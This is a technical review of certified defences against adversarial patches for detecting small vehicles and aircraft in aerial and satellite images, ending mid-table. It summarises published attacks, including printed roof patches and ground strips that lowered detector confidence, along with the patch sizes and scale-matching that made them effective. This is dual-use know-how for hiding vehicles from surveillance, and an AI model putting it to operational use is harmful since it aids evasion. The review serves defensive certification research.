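# Certified robustness to adversarial patches for small targets in aerial and satellite images

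## What a patch certificate promises, and why small overhead targets are hard

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image that an attacker alters to make a computer vision model err. The attacker can set every pixel inside the region but none outside it. In the physical world, the patch is usually something like a printed sticker. A patch certificate is a proof that no such patch, within stated limits of size, shape and place, can cause a particular error. Researchers developed these proofs mostly on everyday and street-level photographs. In aerial and satellite images, a car may be only 15 pixels long, so a guarantee carried over from street scenes can mean something quite different.

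### Detectors, boxes and pixels on the ground

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes. Each box has four coordinates, a class label such as "car", and a confidence between 0 and 1. The operator sets a confidence threshold, and the detector drops every box below it.

To score a detector, evaluators compare its boxes with hand-drawn ones. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A predicted box counts as correct if its label matches and its IoU with the hand-drawn box exceeds some threshold, often 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects the detector finds. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold tends to raise recall and lower precision.

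In overhead imagery, a target's size in pixels depends on the ground sample distance, which is the length on the ground that one pixel covers. At 0.30 m per pixel, a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide (the reference car) occupies 15 by 6 pixels, or 90 in all. At this scale, small position errors lower IoU sharply. If a box of exactly the right size is shifted two pixels lengthwise and two pixels sideways, the overlap is 52 pixels, the union is 128, and the IoU is 0.41, which counts as a miss by the usual standard. The same shift on a car of 150 by 60 pixels leaves an IoU of 0.91.

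A hiding attack uses a patch to make a detector miss an object. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) gives a reason for worrying about this error first: a self-driving car that mistakes another car for a pedestrian can still brake, while one that detects nothing will not. The exact outline of the box matters less for hiding attacks, so certificates tend to use a looser measure, intersection over area (IoA), which is the overlap between the predicted box and the hand-drawn box divided by the area of the hand-drawn box. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) counts an object as found if some predicted box of the right class has an IoA with it above a threshold T, and sets T to 0 for its main results.

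With T at 0, a predicted box only has to overlap the object, which for the reference car can mean one pixel out of ninety. IoA also doesn't penalize oversized boxes, so a "car" box that fills the whole image has an IoA of 1 with every car in it. This type of certificate therefore guarantees an object's presence but only weakly guarantees its position.

### The formal statement

Let x be a clean image and R the set of regions that the attacker may use. Let A(x, R) be the set of all images that result from choosing one region in R and rewriting its pixels in any way at all. Let D be the detector together with its defence, and b the hand-drawn box of the object in question. The object is certified if:

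*for every image x′ in A(x, R), there is a box b′ in D(x′) with the same class label as b and IoA(b, b′) > T.*

This is the definition that Xiang and colleagues use, in slightly simplified notation. The words "for every" make it hard to verify, because a patch of just 4 by 4 pixels in 8-bit colour has more than 10^115 possible contents, too many to try. The same patch has only about a million possible positions in an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Certification procedures therefore check every position by computer and use a mathematical argument to cover all possible contents, including those chosen by an attacker who knows the detector and the defence in full detail.

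Surviving a list of known attacks is much weaker evidence than a certificate, as early patch defences show. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) re-tested two defences that clean up an image before a classifier labels it. One of them, Local Gradient Smoothing, dampens abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Against a standard attack with a 42 by 42 pixel patch, the defended classifier kept 78% accuracy. When the attack accounted for the smoothing, accuracy fell to 14%, and to 3% with a 60 by 60 pixel patch. These patches could only sit in the corners of the image, a weak position for an attacker.

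Results for detectors are similar but less uniform. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared eleven defences for pedestrian detection. Attacks designed around a particular defence got past several of the uncertified ones, although one, PAD, held up fairly well. Against one known attack with a single patch, the two certified defences kept an average precision (a summary of precision over all levels of recall) of about 69% on the YOLOv3 detector, while the best uncertified defences kept 87%. A certificate guarantees a minimum level of performance, and the defence with the highest guaranteed minimum may not perform best against a particular attack.

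The floor may also be lower than the true worst case, because a procedure can fail to certify an object even when no successful attack exists. *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) explains that formal verifiers make the problem tractable by analysing a larger set of perturbations than the attacker really has, so they can reject a model that is robust. The true worst case lies between the certified share and the share that survives actual attacks. For several masking defences of image classifiers, *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports a much smaller gap between these two shares on ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection, than on simpler datasets such as traffic signs.

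### What the certificate is relative to

The set R is part of the guarantee, so a certificate quoted without it is meaningless. Xiang and colleagues designed their defence to run without knowing the patch's size, but they point out that nobody can *certify* robustness to a patch of unknown size, because the proof has to cover a specified set of patches.

Shape is the easiest part of a certificate to generalise. Chiang and colleagues observe that a certificate for a square also covers any shape that fits inside it, because an attacker who controls the square can leave some of its pixels unchanged. But a certificate for a one-metre square doesn't cover a strip 4 m long and 0.25 m wide, which has the same area but doesn't fit inside the square. It also doesn't cover two half-sized patches at opposite ends of a car.

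The certificate is also relative to a particular clean image with a labelled object in it. This matters more in deployment than on a test set, because the operator doesn't know whether an incoming image already contains a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, prove a limitation of the usual masking defences for image classifiers. If a clean image passes the certification check and an attacker then adds a patch that changes the undefended classifier's answer, the defence still recovers the right label, but the patched image can never pass the check. Their method uses additional masks to certify such images, and succeeds for 35.1% of ImageNet images with a patch 16 pixels wide.

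### Where the proofs come from

Chiang and colleagues published the first certified defence against patches in 2020, for image classifiers. For a given patch position, they let every pixel inside the patch take any value from 0 to 1, hold the other pixels fixed, and compute upper and lower bounds on each layer's output in turn. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class, that position is safe. They repeat this for all positions. Most of the work that matters for detectors has since used one of two other approaches.

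A masking certificate uses a fixed set of masks, chosen so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it lies. Under that mask, the attacked and clean images are identical because the mask hides the only pixels that differ. The evaluator can therefore run the detector on masked clean images to determine what it will return on the attacked images under the same mask.

An ablation certificate is based on a vote among the model's separate classifications of many small visible pieces of the image. A patch can touch only a few of these pieces, at most n, so it can switch at most n votes from the leading answer to a rival. This shrinks the lead by at most 2n, so a lead of more than 2n votes is safe whatever the patch contains.

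Detectors were harder to protect than classifiers because they return many boxes instead of one label. Xiang and Mittal extended certified defenses to detectors in 2021 with DetectorGuard, which guarantees that the system either detects part of a certified object or raises an alarm. ObjectSeeker followed in 2022 and needs no alarm. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a 2023 survey by Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, covers classification, detection and segmentation. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extended classifier certificates to models that list every class present in an image, which is closer to detection but still gives no boxes.

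### Certified recall and the three patch locations

Certified recall is the share of all labelled objects for which the certificate holds. The denominator includes objects that the detector misses even without an attack. If a test set has 1,000 cars, the detector finds 800 of them and the procedure certifies 200, then certified recall is 20%. Dividing by the 800 detected cars would give 25%. Certified recall also depends on the confidence threshold, so Xiang and colleagues report it at a fixed level of ordinary recall, for example 0.8.

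Papers usually report results separately for three patch locations. ObjectSeeker defines an over-patch as one that overlaps the object's box, a far-patch as one more than 10% of the image height and width away from the object, and a close-patch as anything in between. Xiang and Mittal used different definitions. Their over-patch lies entirely on the object, and they measured closeness in cells of the network's internal feature grid, so results under the same heading in the two papers are for slightly different attackers.

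The 10% rule also gives odd results in overhead images. In an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels at 0.30 m per pixel, 10% of the width is about 31 m, or nearly seven car lengths, so a patch on the far side of a car park can still count as "close". Over-patches are still by far the hardest case. Xiang and colleagues found that certified recall was the same against a patch anywhere in the image as against over-patches alone.

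### A patch on the roof

A square patch with one-metre sides on the roof of the reference car would be 3.3 pixels wide and cover about 11 of the car's 90 pixels, or an eighth of the car. It would fill about a hundred-thousandth of a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image.

The difficulty is how few pixels of the car the patch leaves uncovered. At 0.30 m per pixel there are 79, whereas at 0.03 m per pixel there would be nearly 7,900. The patch's share of the frame looks negligible and its share of the car looks manageable, but neither fraction shows how few pixels remain, and the share of the car would be the same at any resolution. The proofs also reduce how many of the remaining pixels are usable. A mask that must cover the patch wherever it lies is normally larger than the patch, and in an ablation scheme any piece big enough to show a recognisable part of the car is likely to include some of the roof.

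Masking certificates can do very badly on traffic signs, because a single mask can hide the few central digits that distinguish one speed limit from another. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied a standard masking certificate to sign classifiers, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. One classifier's error rate was about 3% with masks at the border and 50 to 59% with masks over the centre, and only 1.7 to 4.8% of test images were certified. Training the classifiers on masked images raised the certified share to between 53.5 and 60.0%. The training worked because the rest of a sign still carries information about its class, but it is unclear how far the same holds for a car with 79 or fewer pixels left.

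No defence can guarantee detection without false alarms if the patch may cover the whole object. The attacker can paint bare asphalt over a car, and the image can then match, pixel for pixel, a photograph of the same road without the car. A detector's output depends only on the pixels, so it returns the same boxes for both images and either misses the car or reports cars on empty roads. A shadow outside the box might survive, but a shadow alone is poor evidence. Xiang and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, arguing that no human could find the object either.

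The assumption is already doubtful for many objects in ground-level photographs. Xiang and Mittal tested a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, 0.6% of the image, and found that 15.2% of labelled objects in PASCAL VOC and 44.5% in MS COCO, two collections of everyday photographs, had a smaller area than the patch, as did 44.6% in KITTI, a set of driving scenes. They give this as a reason for their low certified recall.

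The limit is far lower for the reference car, which a square of 15 by 15 pixels, or 0.02% of the 1,024-pixel frame, hides completely. ObjectSeeker is usually tested with a square patch that covers 1% of the image. In this frame, that patch would be 102 pixels wide, or 31 m on the ground. It could cover the car and much of the car park, and certified recall against it as an over-patch would be zero for every car in the image, however good the detector.

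## What patch attacks on aerial vehicle detectors have achieved

A patch large enough to cover a whole car can hide it without any special pattern. The patches in published attacks on aerial detectors are much smaller and leave most of the target visible. In some experiments they still prevent detection, and in others they have little effect. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about how serious the threat is. Anyone certifying a detector needs to know why the results differ, because these attacks are the best guide to the patch sizes and placements that a certificate should cover.

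Most of the attacks are digital, meaning the researchers paste the patch into image files. In a physical attack, they print the patch, put it in the scene and photograph it from above. In a white-box attack, the attacker optimises the patch with full knowledge of the target detector. In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises the patch against one detector and uses it on another.

Any sheet of paper on a car's roof hides part of the car, so a fair test also needs a control patch of the same size, in the same place, without an optimised pattern. The pattern's effect is the difference between the two results.

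### Digital attacks on aircraft

In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) tried to hide aircraft from YOLOv2, a detector from 2016. They used DOTA, a collection of satellite and aerial images, cut into 1,024 by 1,024 pixel pieces. For each patch size and placement, they optimised one pattern on 2,200 images, then put it on every aircraft in 850 others. Random-noise patches served as controls.

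Their larger patch was a fifth as wide and a fifth as tall as the aircraft's bounding box, so it covered 4% of the box's area. It cut average precision to 5.6%, while a noise patch of the same size cut it to 52.3%. A patch half as wide, covering 1% of the box, cut average precision to 37.8%, compared with 94.0% for noise. The pattern therefore accounted for roughly half of the larger patch's effect and about nine tenths of the smaller patch's effect, and the rest came from having any object on the aircraft.

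Placement mattered a great deal. With a patch of the larger size beside the aircraft, average precision was still 83.3%, compared with 99.0% for noise. Size also mattered, even for the same pattern. When the researchers shrank the larger pattern to the smaller size, it lowered average precision by 23.6 points from the noise baseline, while the pattern they had optimised at that size lowered it by 56 points.

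Adhikari and colleagues used YOLOv2's own detections on the clean images as the correct answers. These percentages therefore leave out aircraft that YOLOv2 missed from the start, which makes the detector look better. The researchers did not print any patches.

Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, attacked ten detectors, again with aircraft as targets. They scaled each patch to its target's size and tested it both on the aircraft and a short distance above it in the image. The table gives average precision under white-box attacks, with detections on clean images counted as 100%.

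| Detector | Noise patch on aircraft | Adversarial patch on aircraft | Adversarial patch beside aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.2% | 6.3% | 20.7% |
| SSD | 75.7% | 25.1% | 44.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.4% | 32.9% | 30.3% |
| YOLOv3 | 95.1% | 59.2% | 64.5% |
| YOLOv5n | 94.9% | 83.9% | 39.4% |
| YOLOv5s | 95.2% | 63.6% | 60.7% |
| YOLOv5m | 96.4% | 73.5% | 55.2% |
| YOLOv5l | 96.7% | 72.1% | 54.2% |
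| YOLOv5x | 96.6% | 73.9% | 62.7% |
| Swin Transformer | 89.1% | 73.6% | 57.9% |

The paper's headline drop of up to 87.86% is the difference between the noise patch and the adversarial patch on YOLOv2. Its best transfer result, 85.48%, is also for YOLOv2. On the five YOLOv5 models and the Swin Transformer, an adversarial patch on the aircraft lowered average precision by only 11 to 32 points compared with a noise patch.

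For seven of the ten detectors, a patch beside the aircraft was more effective than one on it. Adhikari and colleagues found the opposite for YOLOv2. Lian and colleagues ran no control with noise patches beside the aircraft, reasoning that a patch outside the target hides none of it. They also tested printed patches on scale-model aircraft, but show examples without giving success rates.

An attacker can scale a patch to its target in an image file, but can't resize a printed one as the drone climbs. *Adversarial Patch Attack on Multi-Scale Object Detection for UAV Remote Sensing Images* prepares for this by rescaling the patch according to flight height during optimisation. The physical tests used a small drone at heights from 25 to 120 m. The preprint version, *Adversarial Patch Attack on Multi-Scale Object Detection for Remote Sensing Image* (2022), reports that the method was also effective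 in the real world. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vanishing-Truth Patch*, still name inconsistent performance across target sizes as a basic limitation of earlier attacks. They optimised a single patch for a range of sizes and report high success in hiding targets from three YOLO detectors, in image files rather than physical tests.

### Printed patches above a street and a car park

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, carried out one of the first physical attacks on the detection of real cars from above. They attacked a YOLOv3 detector that they had fine-tuned on overhead images of cars. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 m up, and a car park from a drone at 60 m.

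One of their designs was a printed sheet of 1.19 by 0.84 m on the car's roof. The other was three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 m long and 0.2 m wide. The sheet covers 1.0 m², about an eighth of the reference car's area, and the strips together cover nearly twice as much as the sheet. The attack was white-box, and the researchers also optimised the patches on hundreds of photographs of the same street and car park.

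They measured the objectness score, which is YOLO's confidence that a box contains an object of any kind. In digital tests on the side street, the roof patch lowered this score by 71% on average and the strips by 81%. Random patterns lowered it by 29% on the roof and 22% on the ground. In the car park the roof patch lowered it by 88%, but a random pattern lowered it by 51%.

For the physical tests, Du and colleagues divided each car's mean score with the printed patch by its mean score without it. On the side street, roof patches gave ratios from 0.20 to 0.34, depending on the car, the light and whether the car was moving. The strips gave 0.43 for a grey car and 0.75 for a white one. In the car park they tested only roof patches, and the ratios for three cars were 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75. Whether a lower score means a missed car depends on the confidence threshold. A car whose score falls from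 0.9 to 0.45 is missed at a threshold of 0.5 but still detected at 0.4. In example frames from the car park, the scores of two cars fell from above 0.9 to 0.32 and 0.40, low enough for both to be missed at a threshold of 0.5.

Du and colleagues did not print a random pattern for comparison, but their digital controls give a rough idea of how much of the printed patches' effect plain occlusion could explain. On the side street, printed roof patches lowered the score by 66 to 80%, compared with 29% for a digital random pattern, so occlusion is unlikely to explain that result. It could explain nearly all of the strips' effect on the white car, where the score fell by 25%. It could also explain the 25% drop for the white car in the car park, which was half the drop that random patterns caused digitally in that scene.

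In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) repeated the digital side-street tests and added a third design, with strips along only the two sides of the car. The strips surrounding the car lowered objectness by 85.51%, the roof patch by 72.59% and the side strips by 67.43%. Random patterns in the same places lowered it by 16 to 29%.

However, the surrounding strips' advantage depends on the measure. The roof patch cut average precision from 56.2% on clean images to 6.0%, while the surrounding strips cut it to 7.5%. Even random strips around the car cut it to 27.3%, a large effect that undermines Lian and colleagues' assumption that a patch outside the target needs no control.

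In the physical comparison that Woo and Lee report, roof patches did better than strips on the ground. Woo and Lee suggest that a roof patch moves with the car and stays in view, while the strips work only if they are positioned correctly relative to the car. Their table of physical results is credited to Du and colleagues' earlier paper, and all eleven score ratios and both video frame totals match. The two papers therefore report the same field trial, which includes only two measurements of the strips, both with parked cars in sunlight.

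### A failure in the desert

By contrast, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports no frame in 22 video sequences in which a patch worked as intended. The researchers had a drone follow a Jeep around a desert property in California, usually at a height of 400 feet (about 120 m). They fixed printed patches four feet (1.2 m) square to the Jeep's roof and laid others on the ground along its route.

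The same patches had worked digitally. The team attacked four versions of the detector Faster R-CNN, three of which they had trained further on overhead images. For the version trained on aerial photographs of cars, average precision was 0.45 on clean images, 0.27 with an unoptimised patch of the larger size they tried, and 0.00 with the optimised one. A patch also worked when pasted digitally into the desert footage, and the printed patches had some effect when the researchers photographed them up close with a phone, so neither the scenery nor the printing alone explains the failure.

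Hartnett and colleagues suspect that scale was the main problem. They had optimised some patches on satellite images with 0.30 m pixels, where a patch 160 pixels wide covers 48 m of ground. The printed version was 1.2 m wide, about 40 times narrower. In a digital check, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect. Attackers usually guard against this by randomly rescaling the patch while they optimise it. The team tried this on only one patch, with factors between 0.5 and 2, and saw no improvement.

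Their attack also aimed to maximise the detector's overall error rather than only to hide vehicles, and the patches did this largely by causing false detections on themselves. For the version of the detector trained on drone photographs of a military vehicle, the larger patch cut average precision from 0.71 to 0.02 in digital tests, but average recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The detector still found the vehicle, among many false alarms. Hartnett and colleagues point out that fixing such a patch to the Jeep would be a poor way to hide it. They put it there so that they could film it against many backgrounds. The patches' failure throughout the trial is therefore weaker evidence about hiding attacks than it appears.

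### Size-matched controls and an upper bound

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed the study in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* around controls. They rendered views of a simulated city from heights of 19 to 63 m and put a 2 m × 2 m decal on top of the vehicles. One version of the decal used only colours they had measured from a particular printer. They optimised each decal on seven vehicles and tested it on three others, a box truck and two pickups, in 2,534 views. Rendering gives exact control over height and angle, and *Digital-to-Physical Visual Consistency Optimization for Adversarial Patch Generation in Remote Sensing Scenes* (2024) relies on rendered scenes for a similar reason.

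Shrestha and colleagues attacked four detectors and seven segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. They counted only vehicles that a model found in the clean image, and defined attack success as the share of these that the model missed once the patch was added. To get the net success rate, they subtracted the success rate of an ordinary cargo marking of the same size in the same place.

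Across the four detectors, the adversarial decals hid between 2.9 and 6.8% of the vehicles, and the ordinary marking hid between 1.1 and 4.9%. The decals' net success over the ordinary marking never exceeded 2.6 percentage points. Depending on the detector, the ordinary marking hid between a third and nine tenths as many vehicles as the decals did. When the attack succeeded against RetinaNet, one of the two models the decals were optimised against, the vehicle's confidence score usually fell only slightly below the threshold of 0.5.

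Results for the segmentation models varied much more. Net success was 0.013 to 0.017 on SegFormer-B2, about 0.18 on FCN-R50 and as much as 0.596 on DeepLabv3. But DeepLabv3 had found only 27% of the vehicles in the clean images, compared with at least 85% for FCN-R50, so the 0.596 comes from a small and possibly unusual subset.

Net success also depends on the choice of control. Against the model SegFormer-B0, the decal in printable colours succeeded 12.7% of the time, the ordinary marking 0.1% and a plain grey square 8.2%. Using the grey square as the control instead of the ordinary marking would reduce net success from about 13 percentage points to 4.5.

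Shrestha and colleagues also optimised a separate printable pattern for each of 24 views. All 24 attacks succeeded, whereas the general-purpose decal, which uses one pattern for every vehicle and view, had a 42% success rate. The tailored patterns also erased 26% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal, compared with 3% for the general-purpose pattern. No attacker in the field knows the exact frame in advance, and the researchers call the result an upper bound, not an attack. But a certificate must hold for these patterns too, so success rates for general-purpose patches can be far below the worst case it has to rule out.

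For the physical test, they put the printed decal on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each with and without it from the same position. Shrinking the vehicle and the camera distance by the same factor keeps the vehicle's size in pixels unchanged. Of the 24 pairs of photographs, 21 corresponded to heights within the simulated range. RetinaNet detected the vehicle in both photographs of all 21 pairs. With no successful attacks in 21 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack's success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/21), or 0.133.

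This bound does not show that the detector is safe, because it doesn't exclude a decal that hides one vehicle in eight, which would be a serious problem for many users. Shrestha and colleagues say the bound is also consistent with their simulated success rate of 0.121 from almost directly overhead. At that rate, 21 independent trials would all fail about 7% of the time. RetinaNet's raw success rate over all simulated views was only about 0.05, and at that rate all 21 would fail one time in three, so the test was too small to distinguish perfect transfer from no transfer.

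The trials were also not independent, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. Treating each position as a single trial would raise the bound to about 0.35. The models stood indoors and on a driveway, so the trials left out most of the conditions that affect images of full-sized vehicles outdoors. One attack succeeded at very close range, where RetinaNet's score fell from 0.570 to 0.356, but Shrestha and colleagues excluded it from the calculation because the equivalent height was below the simulated range. They estimate that distinguishing a rate of 0.121 from zero would take about 100 pairs.

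### Is the threat real or overstated?

Du and colleagues conclude that physical attacks on aerial detectors are a realistic threat, while Hartnett and colleagues conclude that the threat may be overstated, although they don't rule out a successful physical attack. The studies differ in the age of their detectors, the distance to the target, the attacker's access and the use of controls, and any of these might explain the disagreement.

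The detector's age explains little of the difference between studies' results. Newer detectors did resist patches on the target better in Lian and colleagues' tests. But Faster R-CNN, which dates from 2015, lost about two thirds of its average precision in those tests. Hartnett and colleagues attacked the same detector, as did Shrestha and colleagues, who achieved almost nothing against it.

A newer model can also appear resistant because the attack was poor. YOLOv5n kept 83.9% of its average precision against the patch that Lian and colleagues optimised for it, but only 75.4% against one they optimised for YOLOv3. Similarly, Shrestha and colleagues' attack on a segmentation model built on the Swin Transformer succeeded 0.5% of the time before they fixed a fault in the optimisation, and 5.9% of the time afterwards.

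Distance probably matters more. In near-overhead views, Shrestha and colleagues' decal had a 69% success rate against SegFormer-B0 at heights of 19 to 30 m, but only 4% at 50 to 63 m. Du and colleagues filmed from 40 and 60 m, and Hartnett and colleagues mostly from about 120 m. But Hartnett and colleagues' desert footage also included descents and close shots, and the patches failed there too.

A better explanation may be whether the attacker optimised the patch for the size at which it would appear. Du and colleagues scaled theirs to match its physical size in the scene, while some of the desert patches were the wrong size by a factor of about 40. Adhikari and colleagues' pattern lost more than half its effect when shrunk, which is consistent with this explanation.

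White-box access does not explain which attacks succeeded. Hartnett and colleagues tested every patched desert image on all four of their models, including the one the patch was made for. Shrestha and colleagues' net success was at most 0.019 on RetinaNet, to which they had full access, and reached 0.026 on YOLOv8n, to which they had none. Access did help Lian and colleagues against the Swin Transformer. A patch on the aircraft left average precision at 73.6% when optimised for that detector and at 79 to 86% when optimised for another. Du and colleagues could also photograph the scene from the camera's position beforehand, which few attackers of a satellite system could do.

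Missing controls make some of the alarming results look stronger than they are, especially Du and colleagues' weaker ones, but they can't explain all of the results. Adhikari and colleagues' smaller patch had a far larger effect than noise, and the printed roof patches on the side street very probably did too.

Shrestha and colleagues cite the studies by Hartnett and colleagues and by Woo and Lee as independent evidence that makes a gap between digital and physical attacks more plausible. But Woo and Lee's physical results come from Du and colleagues, so they are not separate evidence. Those results also show little gap for roof patches on the side street, where the printed versions lowered the score by 66 to 80% and the digital version by 71%.

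These studies show that a printed patch can hide a car when the attacker knows the detector, the place and the scale of the images. Apart from the drone tests at 25 to 120 m, they give little reason to think that one patch will work against many detectors at many heights, but they tested very few cars.

### What this means for a certifier

The dispute over controls matters less for certification than for judging an attack, because a certificate also has to rule out cases where a plain grey square makes the detector miss a car.

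A robustness certificate needs to cover patches both on a vehicle's roof and on the ground nearby. Roof patches had a stronger effect than ground strips in Du and colleagues' field trial, but in Lian and colleagues' digital tests, patches beside the target were more effective than patches on it against most detectors. An attacker can also place patches on the ground without touching the vehicle.

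Extending a certificate from the roof to the surrounding ground may reduce certified recall only slightly if the patch keeps the same size and shape, because patches that overlap the object alone determined certified recall in Xiang and colleagues' tests. Changes in size and shape are harder to accommodate. A certificate for a single one-metre square would cover neither of Du and colleagues' designs, because the roof sheet is 1.19 m long and the other design uses three separate strips, each 3.2 m long.

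## Stating the attacker's patch in metres and pixels

Certificates are stated in pixels, so the first step of any certification is to choose the largest printed patch, in metres, that the certificate should cover and convert its size to pixels. The conversion is a single division, but it's easy to underestimate the result, and an error of one or two pixels matters on a car 15 pixels long.

### The conversion

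A length of L metres spans L/g pixels, where g is the ground sample distance in metres per pixel. For a camera pointing straight down, g is the distance to the target in metres divided by the focal length in pixels. Shrestha and colleagues' simulated camera has a focal length of about 711 pixels, so g is 0.028 m per pixel at 20 m and 0.084 m per pixel at 60 m.

Shrestha and colleagues require a decal to fit on one flat panel of the vehicle without overhanging it. This rules out their own 2 m square for the reference car, which is only 1.8 m wide. The roof sheet that Du and colleagues printed does fit, at 1.189 by 0.841 m (A0 size). The table converts its dimensions to pixels for a camera directly overhead and a tile of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

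| | 0.30 m per pixel | 0.15 m per pixel | 0.075 m per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference car, pixels | 15 × 6 | 30 × 12 | 60 × 24 |
| Roof patch, pixels | 4.0 × 2.8 | 7.9 × 5.6 | 15.9 × 11.2 |
| Patch's share of the car | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Car's share of the tile | 0.009% | 0.034% | 0.14% |
| Patch's share of the tile | 0.001% | 0.004% | 0.017% |

The reference car is a realistic size for satellite images. *xView* is a satellite dataset with 0.30 m pixels and about a million labelled objects. *A Comparison of Super-Resolution and Nearest Neighbors Interpolation Applied to Object Detection* (2019) reports that cars in xView measure about 13 by 7 pixels, which is about 91 pixels in total, compared with 90 for the reference car.

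A patch can cover a smaller share of a car's box than of the car itself. xView's boxes are upright rectangles, and *cofga* (2021) points out that such boxes include pixels that don't belong to the object. If the reference car is parked at 45 degrees to the image's edges, its box is nearly 15 pixels square, with an area of 220 pixels. The roof patch still covers 12% of the car, but only 5% of the box.

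If a certificate covers upright squares and the car can be parked at any angle, the square has to be as wide as the patch's diagonal. For the roof sheet, the diagonal is 1.46 m, which raises the required width from 4.0 to 4.9 pixels at 0.30 m per pixel.

### Why 1% of the image is the wrong unit

The usual benchmark patch is a square covering 1% of the image, which is a reasonable size for everyday photographs. *Scale Match for Tiny Person Detection* (2019) defines an object's relative size as the square root of the share of the image that its bounding box covers. By this measure the patch has a size of 0.1 and the average COCO object 0.19, so the patch is about half as wide as a typical object. But Xiang and colleagues found that 47.2% of COCO objects and 9.7% of VOC objects cover less than 1% of the image.

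The reference car has a relative size of 0.009 in a 1,024-pixel tile. In the same tile, the benchmark patch is 31 m wide on the ground and covers as much area as 116 reference cars or 944 of Du and colleagues' roof sheets.

If such a patch is allowed to lie on top of the car, certified recall is zero for good and bad defences alike, so the test provides no information about realistic patches.

The percentage also depends on how the operator cuts up the image. *xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) describes images about 3,000 pixels wide and cuts them into 300-pixel pieces for its own detector. *A Large Contextual Dataset for Classification, Detection and Counting of Cars* (Mundhenk, Konjevod and colleagues, 2016) introduces COWC, a collection of overhead images at 0.15 m per pixel, and tests on scenes 2,048 pixels wide. *Small-Object Detection in Remote Sensing Images with End-to-End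 Edge-Enhanced GAN* (2020) uses 256-pixel tiles from the same collection.

| Collection | Car, pixels | Image or piece | Width of a 1% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| xView | about 13 × 7 | whole image, about 3,000 pixels wide | 300 pixels, 90 m |
| xView | about 13 × 7 | 300-pixel piece | 30 pixels, 9 m |
| COWC | 24–48 × 10–20 | 2,048-pixel scene | 205 pixels, 31 m |
| COWC | 24–48 × 10–20 | 256-pixel tile | 26 pixels, 3.8 m |

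When patch size is set as a percentage of the image, an evaluator can make the xView patch ten times narrower just by cropping, without any change to the attacker. Quoting a smaller percentage doesn't solve this problem. Even a patch covering 0.01% of a 1,024 × 1,024-pixel tile has 105 pixels, more than the reference car at 0.30 m per pixel.

The benchmark is also a poor match for the targets in other overhead collections. *A Normalized Gaussian Wasserstein Distance for Tiny Object Detection* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the mean object size, measured as the square root of the box's area, as 156.6 pixels in VOC, 99.5 in COCO, 55.3 in DOTA and 12.8 in AI-TOD, a collection of aerial images for research on tiny objects. In AI-TOD-v2, a relabelled version, 86% of objects are smaller than 16 pixels and none is larger than 64, according to *Reviving the Discarded High-Resolution Feature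 for Transformer-Based Tiny Object Detection* (2026). The images are 800 pixels wide, so a 1% patch is 80 pixels wide. Every object in the collection is smaller than the patch, compared with about half of the objects in COCO.

DOTA looks less extreme. *DOTA* (2017) reports that 57% of its objects have boxes 10 to 50 pixels high, compared with 43% in COCO. But DOTA also labels much larger things, such as bridges up to 1,200 pixels long. *Enhanced Detection of Tiny Objects in Aerial Images* (2025) reports that even a version of DOTA 2.0 limited to vehicles, ships, planes and storage tanks has an average object of about 47 by 47 pixels. That is about 25 times the area of the reference car, so a dataset's average object size is a poor substitute for the size of the target the operator cares about.

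Several models of drone took the photographs in VisDrone, so no single ground sample distance converts pixels to metres for the whole set.

### Contaminated width

Masking and ablation proofs assume that pixels outside the patch are identical in the clean and attacked images. A printed patch violates this assumption around its edges, because several steps between the scene and the detector mix neighbouring pixels. A certificate against a physical patch therefore has to cover the whole contaminated width, which is the patch's width in pixels plus the margin affected by this mixing.

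The first cause is misalignment. The roof sheet is 3.96 pixels long at 0.30 m per pixel, but its ends rarely line up with pixel boundaries, so it can touch five pixels in a row. In general, the maximum number of pixels a patch can touch in a row is its length in pixels, rounded up, plus one.

Resampling widens the region again. Lam and colleagues' images went through orthorectification, which corrects for terrain and camera angle and places the image on a map grid. Mundhenk and colleagues converted images from six sources to a common 0.15 m per pixel. In such steps, each new pixel is a weighted average of old ones. If the old and new pixels are the same size, bilinear interpolation uses the two nearest old pixels along each axis and can widen the contaminated region by one pixel, from five to six. Bicubic interpolation uses four and can widen it by three, from five to eight.

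The next table assumes a patch lined up with the pixel grid, one bilinear resampling and a perfectly sharp lens.

| Metres per pixel | Patch alone | Contaminated region | Share of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 15.9 × 11.2 | 18 × 14 | 18% |
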